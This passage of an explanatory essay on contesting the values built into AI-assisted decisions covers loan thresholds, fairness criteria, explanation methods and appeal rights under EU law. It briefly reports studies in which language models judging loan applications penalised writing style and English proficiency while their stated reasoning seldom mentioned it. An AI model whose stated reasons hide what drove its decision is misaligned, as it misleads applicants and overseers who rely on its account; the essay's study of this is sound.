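# Distributed Contestation of Values as a Check on AI-Assisted Decisions

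## What it means to contest the values in an automated decision

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which a model's score, ranking or recommendation settles or shapes the outcome, with or without human sign-off. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies make such decisions about loans, jobs, care and benefits. Each decision rests on a prediction and on judgements that the data cannot supply, such as which facts about a person may count against them, or how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to avoid one bad approval. When developers and managers build such a judgement into a system's goal, categories, data, thresholds or rules, it becomes an embedded value. Distributed value contestation is an arrangement in which many separate people and groups can challenge embedded values and receive an answer. The phrase is descriptive and does not name a school of thought.

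### A loan decision

A bank might use a model to screen applications for personal loans. The applicant supplies data such as income and rent, and the bank adds records of existing debts and past repayments. A model trained on earlier borrowers uses this data to produce a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank offers loans to applicants who score above a fixed probability, called the decision threshold, and refuses the rest.

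The bank made a value choice at each of those steps. It chose to predict repayment rather than whether a loan would leave the borrower better off. It decided that a payment missed several years ago still counts. And its threshold reflects how bad it considers a wrongful refusal compared with a default, a comparison that can be written as arithmetic.

A loan officer may also have to sign off on the result. Whether that changes anything depends on what the officer is able and allowed to do. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) counts a review as human intervention only if the reviewer has both the competence and the authority to alter the output. The checklist in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds capacity, diligence and independence. Guidelines on the EU's General Data Protection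 Regulation (GDPR) class a decision as fully automated when the person at the end has no real power to change it. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) calls that person a *nuncius*, a mere messenger for the machine. An applicant who gets only a refusal letter cannot tell whether the officer who signed it could have changed the decision.

The bank here is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. It need not have built the model; a software firm or a credit bureau may have done part of the work. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank makes a decision about. Stakeholders are a larger group that includes everyone who is affected by the system or has a legitimate interest in it, such as loan officers, debt-advice charities and the wider public.

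### Contesting, and what resembles it

Contestation is an explicit challenge to a decision or system that demands reasons, a remedy or a change from those responsible. A system or institution is contestable if it allows such challenges and responds to them.

A challenge to an automated decision can concern an error or a value. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank used an outdated record, she can bring an error challenge, because the decision was wrong by the bank's own standards. Even if the record is right, she can bring a value challenge by arguing that a fixed ratio is a poor way to judge someone who has paid a higher rent on time for years. She would then accept that the bank applied its standards correctly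 but dispute the standards themselves.

Much of the computer science research on unwelcome decisions concerns recourse rather than contestation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports a common definition of recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision through inputs they can act on. Lawyers use the word differently, to mean the righting of a wrong. In the computer science sense, a bank might offer recourse by telling an applicant that paying off one credit card would have changed the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by the person's attitude to the decision, which someone seeking recourse takes to be correct and someone contesting it takes to be incorrect.

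Huang and Grote add that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant named Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can act on the first fact by gaining another year of experience, but the second gives him grounds to have the decision revoked now. An employer who reports only the first fact keeps those grounds from him.

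Recourse also does not change the values embedded in a decision system. If every refused applicant followed the bank's advice and returned with a higher score, the bank would still use the same inputs and threshold, and would have taught its customers to adapt to them. Huang and Grote note that institutions can use such recommendations to steer people's conduct.

Contestation requires more of the deployer than feedback does. When a user adjusts a rating or marks a recommendation as unwelcome, the deployer may use or ignore that information. European law distinguishes between the two. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person must at least have the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest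 the decision.

Sarra argues that contesting a decision must mean more than the other rights listed with it, or the law would not have listed it separately. The word goes back to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, when the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for a judge to decide. On this reading, a bank that must let people contest its decisions owes them a hearing, a chance to bring evidence, and a decision from someone impartial. The bank does not meet this duty if it merely files the applicant's opinion, or if an officer checks that the software ran properly and confirms the refusal without speaking to the applicant.

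Quiet resistance is harder to classify. An applicant may take her business elsewhere, and a loan officer who distrusts the model may adjust the entries until it gives the score he thinks is right. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on political and organisational theory in which contestation includes local resistance to a norm and informal whistleblowing as well as formal complaints. That breadth has some merit, since people with no recognised way to object may have no other option. But the bank never has to answer the officer who fudges an entry, and the next applicant at another branch faces the same rule. Whistleblowers differ because they state a charge. An objection works as a check only if someone must respond to it, so the challenger needs standing, a recognised entitlement to bring a challenge and have it answered.

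### A narrow and a wide definition

Researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover. In August 2026, Huang and Grote proposed a narrow definition, under which contestability means giving decision subjects information they can use to support a demand for revocation. "Revocation" here covers several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. The information need not explain how the model works, and a statement of the model's uncertainty could qualify. But it must be compelling, which for Huang and Grote means evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review though perhaps not to overturn the decision. They treat the relationship between decision-maker and subject as adversarial because a bank, for example, may have reasons to keep an applicant from finding its mistake.

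Most of the narrow definition's omissions are deliberate. Huang and Grote assume full automation and so set the loan officer aside, as a complication that deserves its own paper. They also put questions about the model as a whole under a separate heading, justification. These include whether the model is reliable, whether it is fair across groups, and whether the bank should use it at all. They assign the work on reliability to experts, and the public receives an assurance that the experts have done it. Applicants can still contest some values under the narrow definition. For example, an applicant whom the model would have accepted had she been of another race can demand that the decision be revoked, because law or accepted norms already rule out using race. The definition does not cover a complaint that the bank sets its threshold too high for everybody.

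The wide definition dates from 2022, when the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues published a framework for contestable AI. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a contestable system is open and responsive to human dispute and intervention throughout its lifecycle. In Alfrink's poster *Contestable AI by Design*, developers build in safeguards, and human controllers, such as the loan officer, correct or override outputs. Decision subjects use explanations and ask for human intervention, and third parties scrutinise the system on behalf of individuals and groups. The wide definition therefore covers the complaint about the threshold, which the charity can raise before the bank has refused anyone.

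Huang and Grote object that this treats justification as part of contestability, even though the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may differ from what one applicant needs. The objection is persuasive. A bank could document its model, consult a panel and let its officers override scores, and call the system contestable even if Aisha had no way to discover that her record was out of date. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) makes a related distinction between contestability for expert users and contestation by decision subjects.

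Even the wide definition leaves it unclear what counts as contesting AI. Balayn and colleagues point to harms earlier in the production chain, such as poor labour conditions and the misuse of personal data. They also ask whether protests against data centres by activists in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands count. Long production chains create the "many hands" problem, in which several firms have shaped a score and each can point to another when someone challenges it.

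Writers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Huang and Grote leave it to the decision subject to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. For value challenges, the operator probably has to bear the burden, since an applicant can hardly disprove choices she cannot see. Value challenges also need the wide scope, because the bank has settled its values before it decides on anyone. The narrow definition is still useful for testing whether a particular person could use the rights that a framework gives her on paper.

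### Political theory, then computing and law

The idea of contestation has roots in political theory. Philip Pettit writes in the republican tradition, which understands freedom as non-domination, or not living at the mercy of another's unchecked power. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he argues that democracy needs a contestatory side as well as an electoral one. He observes that few of us would call a regime democratic, however clean its elections, if it had no means of contestation such as a viable opposition or an independent judiciary.

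In a dialogue that Mantzavinos composed from Pettit's writings, the speakers agree that non-domination requires both a constitution under which no single unconstrained body governs and constant vigilance by citizens. A student then objects that republicans have neglected domination in markets. The objection applies to the loan, because customers do not elect a bank's managers. They can try another bank, but without a right to contest they cannot make this one explain its decision.

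Chantal Mouffe gives a reason to distrust agreement. As White (2014) summarises it, her "agonistic" model of democracy calls for bringing underlying conflicts of value fully into view and working through them, rather than burying them in an oppressive consensus. A bank's consultation might well end in agreement on a threshold if the people the bank refuses most often took no part. Alfrink's poster applies Mouffe's term to system design, recommending "agonistic" development in which stakeholders take part while a team is designing a system and gathering its data.

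Early computing research on contestability focused on challenges by professionals. In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues set out contestability as a design aim in their work on a machine-learning system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapists were both expert users of the system and the people it evaluated, and the designers worried that its output might be used as a "blunt assessment tool". According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers wanted users to be able to trace an output to the reasons for it, correct errors and record disagreement.

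Marco Almada brought the idea of contestability into data-protection law with *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), which found several weaknesses in the right to human intervention. It was unclear whether the right covered decisions that a model influences but does not make. People might lack the information to invoke it, and the human who intervenes might add their own biases. Almada proposed contestability by design, which would make contestability a requirement at each stage of a system's life.

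In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan returned to expert users, mainly lawyers who use predictive software in litigation. They argued that explanation alone treats objections as exceptions to be handled outside the system. They wanted tools that professionals could question and correct as they work, and they hoped to serve decision subjects too. They also pointed to an older right under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Those reasons can help her challenge the decision, but the right gives her no say over the lender's rule.

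Australia's 2019 draft AI ethics framework made contestability a principle in its own right, the first framework to do so as far as Lyons and colleagues know. They analysed 65 submissions to the consultation, most of them from academics and companies, and found no agreement on whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. Some submissions wanted to allow class actions, or to let groups bring challenges on behalf of an affected person. The information commissioner's office in Victoria also wanted to let people bring challenges if an algorithm might affect them in future.

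### What makes contestation distributed

Contestation is distributed when many challengers, independent of one another and of the deployer, have more than one place to take a challenge.

Having many challengers matters because each sees different things. A refused applicant knows about one refusal, and several Australian submissions warned that discrimination is hard to perceive from that position. A debt-advice charity with many clients may notice that the model marks down people with irregular pay. A loan officer sees files that neither the applicant nor the charity sees. Challengers will also care about different things, which matters more when the dispute is about values than when it is about a wrong figure in a record.

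If a bank picks, pays and briefs its own customer panel, the panel is likely to raise the concerns the bank is ready to hear. Challengers should also be independent of each other. If several groups copy the same complaint, they have made only one challenge, and if they all depend on the same funder, they may all drop it together.

Lyons and colleagues distinguish internal review, by the body that made the decision, from external review by a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court. A bank, for example, is often best placed to reverse its own decision, but if it hears every appeal, it also decides which of its values are open to appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore holds that providers should not decide whether reviewers have jurisdiction, that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that their findings should lead to policy changes as well as individual remedies. Outsiders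 can seek review only if they have notice, evidence and the means to pursue a case.

Central oversight assigns the checking to one authority, such as a supervisor appointed by the bank, an internal board or a regulator. That authority can open inquiries without waiting for a refused applicant to notice a problem and complain, and it can inspect all the decisions, not just the applicant's own. Some of the Australian submissions asked for independent oversight and proactive checks so that the burden would not rest on victims alone. Central oversight is weaker when values are in dispute, because it relies on one body's view of what matters. A board that regards a wrongful refusal as a minor inconvenience can work diligently and never raise the matter. A supervisor may also slip into confirming whatever the model recommends. The same institution can support distributed contestation as well. For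 example, a regulator that inspects banks on its own schedule may also be required to hear and answer a charity's complaint.

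## Finding the value choices and separating them from errors

Banks do not usually publish a list of the value choices behind their lending decisions, so people have to find those choices before they can challenge them. A bank makes some of them before it has a model, when it decides to automate lending and chooses what to predict. It makes others when it picks the inputs, the threshold and a standard of fairness. Challenging any of these choices requires different evidence from challenging an error.

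### Automation, outcome and inputs

An organisation that automates a decision has judged the outcome predictable enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge that tested how well models could predict people's life outcomes. The low scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, agencies that rely on it may pass up more effective and consistent programmes. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, they may waste public money and harm the people the programmes should help, as happened to families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An agency cannot learn from accuracy tests which of these mistakes is worse. Someone who contests automation itself would claim that predictions of this quality do not justify giving up case-by-case judgement, even if no better model exists. Freiesleben, Meding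 and König raise another objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, where they doubt that organisations should automate decisions at all if they cannot give people the evidence needed to contest them.

The bank must also turn a vague goal into something it can measure. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that uses the probability of a missed payment as its measure of "creditworthiness". On that measure, a borrower who pays a week late every month but always clears the debt is a bad risk. She could object that the bank is predicting the wrong thing, even if its predictions are accurate.

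These choices can be hard to trace. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months that one of its authors spent working in a corporate data science team. A subsidiary the paper calls CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their approval data. The team then turned to credit scores, because market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. CarCorp had scores for only about 10 percent of its leads, and only as ranges, one of which ran from 476 to 525. The models did little better than chance at sorting people in that range, and the company halted the project.

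If the models had worked, CarCorp would have treated a score of 490 as a mark of a poor lead. Nobody had argued that people with such scores deserve fewer offers. The rule came from a series of substitutions, each made because there wasn't enough data for the previous version. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely consider moral questions explicitly when they work out such formulations. A challenger may therefore need the history of a project as well as its final specification.

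Choosing a system's inputs means deciding which facts may count for or against a person. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, describe how bias can enter when a few features stand in for a complicated reality, or when an apparently neutral feature closely tracks membership of a disadvantaged group. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, stress that choosing what data to collect already involves value judgments. If a loan form offers only "employed" and "unemployed", it cannot record that an applicant left work to care for a parent, so the model never receives that information. The applicant could argue that the bank should add a category or ignore employment status altogether.

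A language model's decision may depend on things that no application form asks about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes tests in which models decided on loan applications that differed only in how the applicant wrote. In one pair, an applicant wanted $73,937 for a vacation. The model rejected the casually worded version, calling the vacation a "significant red flag", but approved the formal version on the grounds that the applicant's financial strength outweighed that concern. In another test, Google's Gemma 3 12B favoured applications in flawless English over error-laden ones with the same financial details. The average effect was small, but the model mentioned language proficiency in only about 1 percent of its stated reasoning, so an applicant who read that reasoning usually wouldn't learn that her English had counted against her.

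### The threshold

Suppose a repaid loan is worth B to the bank, a default costs L, and a refusal is worth nothing either way. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approving her is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. The bank should approve her when that is positive, which means when

p > L / (L + B).

B is also what the bank gives up when it refuses someone who would have repaid. With L = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the bank decides that avoiding such refusals matters more, perhaps because it now counts the borrower's loss as well as its own lost interest, B might rise to 3 and the threshold would fall to 9/12, or 0.75.

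Suppose 1,000 people apply and the model's probabilities are exactly right. The model gives 500 of them a repayment probability of 0.95, 300 a probability of 0.8, and 200 a probability of 0.5.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 800 |
| Approved applicants who default | 25 | 85 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 340 | 100 |

At 0.9, the bank approves only the top group, and 5 percent of them default. It refuses 240 people in the middle group and 100 in the bottom group who would have repaid. At 0.75, it approves the middle group too, which adds 60 defaults. The model is the same in both columns, and only a value judgment has changed. Each threshold gives the better result under the value of B used to set it. With B = 1, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 would turn a gain of 250 into a loss of 50, while with B = 3 it would raise the gain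 from 1,200 to 1,380.

The difference comes entirely from the 300 people in the middle. Approving them brings 240 repaid loans and 60 defaults, so approving them is better whenever a default is less than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A debt-advice charity that wants the bank to approve this group therefore only has to persuade it that the ratio is below four, without defending an exact figure for B.

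A challenger can also use the formula to work out the ratio of harms from the threshold, which helps because organisations often adopt a threshold without stating any ratio. A threshold t implies that a default is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so 0.9 implies that a default is nine times as bad, and one half implies that the two are equally bad. Dominitz and Manski (2025) observe in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that users of predictions commonly apply a conventional threshold, such as one half, to everyone, although the best threshold may differ from person to person. For example, a refusal may do far more harm to someone who needs a loan for an urgent repair than to someone who wants a holiday.

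The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over five years exceeds 1.66 percent. If the medication always worked, that threshold would imply that a missed cancer is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to kidneys from deceased donors, where the choice is whether to keep a kidney in the usual allocation sequence or take it out. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, which gives a threshold of two thirds. It also reports results for weights from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 0.91 down to 0.1. If a bank published results for a similar range of weights, its challengers would have much less work to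 do.

Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk. Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad an error would be. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* traces the argument to Churchman (1948) and Rudner (1953), and to Heather Douglas's restatement in 2000. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of such values has become less popular among philosophers since then. Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) extends the argument to machine learning, where designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values.

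It is less clear how far the argument applies to the model itself. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values shape choices inside the learning algorithm as well as its data and the decisions made from its output. Sterkenburg thinks some of the arguments for this are too hasty, because designers also have reasons that concern only how well an algorithm learns, though he agrees that acting on those reasons brings in other values. This matters to someone challenging a bank's decision because the bank can defend some technical choices by showing that they make its scores more accurate, but it can't use accuracy to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is.

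Some systems have no written threshold. If a bank asked a language model to approve or refuse each application, how the model weighed wrong approvals against wrong refusals would appear only in its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, developed a way to recover such weights. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for the probability that a patient had a condition, asked separately for a diagnosis or a deferral, and calculated the relative weights on the possible outcomes that best fitted the answers. The recovered weights accounted for 61 to 82 percent of decisions, depending on the model, while the weights the models reported when asked accounted for only 24 to 60 percent. Telling a model which weights to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.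 A bank's written instructions are therefore weak evidence of the values its system applies, and a challenger would do better to ask for the decisions.

There may also be no value choice to find. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, point out that if nobody states how bad one kind of error is, no threshold exists and no action is justified. They removed this information for one or both kinds of error from half of their test problems, then asked models small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware to say what was missing. Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the models answered correctly in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to at least 85 percent. If a model without this fine-tuning approves or refuses when the information is missing, it has applied a weighting that nobody at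 the bank chose.

### Fairness between groups

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending. They found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. As Simon and colleagues recount, the two sides used different standards of fairness.

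The loan example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants live in a northern district and half in a southern one, and the scores are equally reliable in both. The north has 300 applicants at 0.95, 100 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.5, while the south has 200, 200 and 100. With a threshold of 0.9, the bank refuses 130 of the 415 northerners who would have repaid, or 31 percent, and 210 of the 400 southerners who would have repaid, or just over half. A southerner can fairly complain that reliable borrowers from her district are more likely to be refused. The bank can also fairly say that it treats everyone with the same score alike, and that it could close the gap at this level only by setting a different threshold for each district.

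Lowering the threshold to 0.75 for everyone would cut the share to about 12 percent in both districts. This would largely remove the complaint about fairness without changing the bank's standard of fairness. A challenger should therefore check whether an objection to unequal treatment is really an objection to the threshold.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It holds that the right threshold depends on how one values all four possible outcomes. For a bank, these are a repaid loan, a default, a justified refusal and a wrongful refusal. Simon and colleagues cite a count of more than twenty definitions of fairness in AI research. Yurrita and colleagues note that some criteria are incompatible, and want people with different standpoints to negotiate between them instead of leaving the choice to machine-learning practitioners.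 Anyone who challenges a fairness criterion has to name the criterion that should replace it and accept the trade-offs of the replacement.

### Errors by the decision-maker's own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues give the most precise account so far of when an automated decision is mistaken. They call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about. For a bank, that means approving exactly the people who will repay. The standard is whatever aim the decision-maker has adopted, so a normatively correct decision need not be morally right.

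When a bank decides on a loan, it can't know whether the applicant will repay, so it has to rely on probabilities. The epistemically correct decision is to approve the loan if the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's features, is above the threshold the bank has chosen, and to refuse it otherwise. In symbols, the condition for approval is P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, x is her features and τ is the threshold. The bank's actual decision can differ from the correct one because the bank has only an estimate of the probability and its own record of the features, and either can be wrong.

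In the example with 1,000 applicants, the probabilities are exactly right, so every decision is epistemically correct at either threshold. But at 0.9 the bank makes 365 normatively incorrect decisions: 25 approvals and 340 refusals. Those 340 people would have repaid, but they would find no faults in the model if they examined it.

### Why explanations are weak grounds

Researchers have long hoped that explanations of a model's output would help people contest it. An applicant could compare the explanation with common sense and object if the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues proved for three popular explanation methods that, even if the common-sense rule is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong for some possible applicant with similar features.

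A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received the other decision. In one study, a decision tree trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should win approval. If the two cases deserve the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but the explanation does not show which. Perhaps the tree should have refused both. In a slightly altered version of one of the study's counterexamples, the threshold for approval is a 0.5 probability of repayment. One applicant has a true probability of 0.2, and the model estimates 0.4 and refuses her. A similar applicant has a true probability of 0.26, but the model estimates 0.52 and approves him. Both true probabilities are below the threshold, so his approval is the mistake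 and her refusal should stand.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each feature a weight. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, so asking for more raised the score, the opposite of what most people would expect. This is even weaker evidence, because a score can be wrong without changing any decision. If the threshold is 0.5, a model that gives an applicant 0.8 still makes the right decision when her true probability is 0.6.

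Anchors are sets of conditions that all but guarantee the model's decision for similar cases. For example, a simpler tree refused every applicant in the training data who had a low checking-account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months, so those two conditions form an anchor. Suppose an experienced loan officer is sure that applicants with good savings should get such loans. If the officer is right, the tree was wrong about the ten people in the training data who met both the anchor and the officer's rule. Applicants who don't meet both learn only that the tree makes mistakes about other people, while those who do could cite the officer's rule directly and would hardly need the anchor.

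The common-sense rules can also fail. A lender may approve an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical 17-year-old, because only one of them can legally sign the contract. Since most models err somewhere, proof of a nearby error is weak evidence that any one refusal was wrong. Such proof might still meet the lower bar that Huang and Grote set, which requires only enough evidence to trigger a review.

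These results apply to error challenges. Explanations can help more with value challenges, where people often object to the model using a certain fact at all, such as Kenji's race. But the explanation has to match how the model made its decision, and the stated reasoning in the loan tests on writing style did not.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a decision-maker's own standards, should lead it to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the same process can produce many models that perform about equally well but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains ten such models, and seven refuse an applicant while three approve her. Whichever decision is correct, a model picked at random from the ten has at least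 a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. The bank can reply that most of its models still refuse her. The disagreement shows that the decision depends on arbitrary training choices, but someone has to decide how much disagreement is enough to reverse it.

An applicant has a stronger case when the model's input data about her is wrong. Suppose her bank file includes a court judgment against someone else with the same name. The model gives her a repayment probability of 0.84 with the judgment and 0.93 without it. If the approval threshold is 0.9 and she can prove the mix-up, the bank has to approve her or go against its model's prediction. To find such mistakes, applicants need to see the data the bank holds on them, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want them to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

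The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating by detection software might produce her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. A loan applicant with a patchy work record might show a signed contract for a permanent job. The model may have been right about people with the applicant's recorded features, but the bank now knows more about her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all available evidence, and offer a proof that using more features does not increase wrong decisions on average if the predictions are ideal. If the decision threshold is not one half, this holds only when each error is weighted by how serious it is, because a cautious bank that learns more may refuse many additional people who would have repaid. In practice, the bank also has no model of how much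 a job contract matters, so the applicant has to negotiate.

All of this costs money. A bank would have to train extra models, read what applicants send in, and open its system to queries, which may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that without such evidence the right to contest a decision means little. They also assume that both sides want the correct decision, and they leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

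### What a value challenge needs

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision-maker's own norms. They recognise that a student might argue that her school should not punish the use of AI in exams, or that its threshold leads to too many false accusations, but their three kinds of evidence are not meant for such arguments. This restriction has a practical advantage, since a bank cannot easily dismiss an argument based on its own principles. But it also leaves most of the 340 without grounds for a challenge, because while some may have overruling evidence, the rest can object only to the threshold.

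A challenger who raises that objection must first show that the bank had a choice. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) reports an argument by Kraemer and colleagues that people with different values can have rational grounds to design the same algorithm differently. The challenger can make the point concrete by naming a different threshold, target or set of inputs the bank could have used.

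She then needs evidence about many people, because she can learn almost nothing from one refusal about whether a threshold is too high. The table above has the right form, but a real bank could not fill in its last row from its own records, because it sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists this problem, known as selective labels, among five ways in which a recorded outcome can misrepresent what people care about. A bank could estimate the missing figure by approving a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and recording who repays. An individual applicant cannot run that test, but a charity or a regulator could demand it.

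Complete figures would show what each threshold does, but not which result is better. To argue that one result is better, the challenger needs a reason that the bank, or someone who can overrule it, will take seriously. This could be a law, a promise the bank has made to serve poorer customers, or an argument that the bank has left the borrower's losses out of B. The bank may have a good answer, since a default can ruin the borrower too. If counting that harm raises L from 9 to 27, the threshold returns to 0.9 even with B = 3. Reasonable people will disagree about such figures, and someone still has to turn their differing views into a single number. If the challenge succeeds, the remedy is to change the rule for everyone, not just to reverse one refusal.

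### Where errors and values blur

It is not always clear whether a complaint is about an error or a value. A borrower who pays late but in full can say the model was wrong to class her as a bad risk, since the bank's aim is to lend to people who repay. The bank can say the model was right, since it predicts missed payments and she misses them. Which it is depends on whether the model is judged by the bank's stated aim or by the outcome the bank measures.

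Faulty records of outcomes make the problem worse. Passi and Barocas describe policing models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of it. Developers usually test such a model on data with the same fault, so it can score well at predicting arrests even when it is wrong about who commits crimes. Someone has to challenge the choice of outcome before anyone can see these errors.

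The threshold can also mix value choices with errors. Dominitz and Manski show that the best threshold for a correct model may be a poor one for a flawed model. A bank that distrusts its scores might raise its threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 as a precaution. An outsider who calculated a ratio of nine from that threshold would overestimate how much the bank cares about defaults. If the outsider then asked the bank to reconsider its priorities, the bank might offer to fix the model instead.

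Repeated error challenges can also turn into value challenges. If one applicant wins on appeal by showing a job contract, the bank has corrected one decision, but if fifty do, it should probably start asking for contracts on the form, which changes its inputs. A reviewer who treats each case as a separate error will not notice the pattern. A reviewer who treats every complaint as a claim of error may also find the record accurate and close the file without answering an objection to the rule. Applicants can guard against this by stating the alleged error and the objection to the rule separately, and the bank should have to say which it has answered.

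## Appeals and human review of single decisions

A person who thinks a decision about her rests on an error, or on a standard she rejects, usually has to start with an appeal, which is a request that the deployer or a body above it reconsider that one decision. An appeal includes human review if a person with the authority to change the decision reconsiders it. Laws in Europe and some American states require appeals, human review, or both for certain AI-assisted decisions. Appeals can correct many errors, but most leave the rule behind the decision unchanged.

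### The steps of an appeal

Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.9 and refuses two applicants. As in an earlier example, Ana's file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, which lowers her probability below the threshold. Beth's file is accurate and her probability is 0.8, but she thinks the bank should lend to people like her.

Before applicants can appeal, the bank has to tell them that it refused them, that a model played a part, and how to appeal. Fewer people will appeal if the bank explains how to do so only on a web page than if it explains this in the refusal letter.

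The letter should also give reasons. "Does not meet our lending criteria" helps neither Ana nor Beth. "Court judgment on file" is enough for Ana to spot the mistake, but Beth needs her score, the threshold and the bank's reasons for setting it there. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends short letters that connect the facts of a case to factors listed in a published rulebook and explain how the decision-maker balanced competing values. In such a letter to Beth, the bank would have to admit that it treats a default as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

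The bank then decides what an applicant may submit and who may help her. A form that accepts only corrected documents would work for Ana but not for Beth. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes and were asked to imagine that an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals had flagged them. The city had designed the system to score reported addresses but had not put it into use. The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information they received. They also wanted support from the city and from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what. An online form that each person fills in alone offers little of this.

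The choice of reviewer matters differently for each applicant. The bank could correct Ana's record and run the model again, and she would get her loan without any human judgement. Beth would get the same answer from a rerun or from a new officer who had to apply the same threshold, however carefully he read her file.

If an appeal succeeds, the bank must choose a remedy. Approving Ana's loan may not be enough if the house she wanted has already gone to another buyer, or if the credit bureau still holds the false record and passes it to the next lender. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests compensation where appropriate, and recommends that deployers publish short deadlines and never treat silence as a refusal.

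Finally, the bank decides what to record and whom to tell. It could close both files, or report Beth's objection to the threshold to the managers who set it. Reporting takes the least effort of all the steps, and it is the step her objection most depends on.

### European and British law

The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the result. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign off on refusals if the officer nearly always follows the score.

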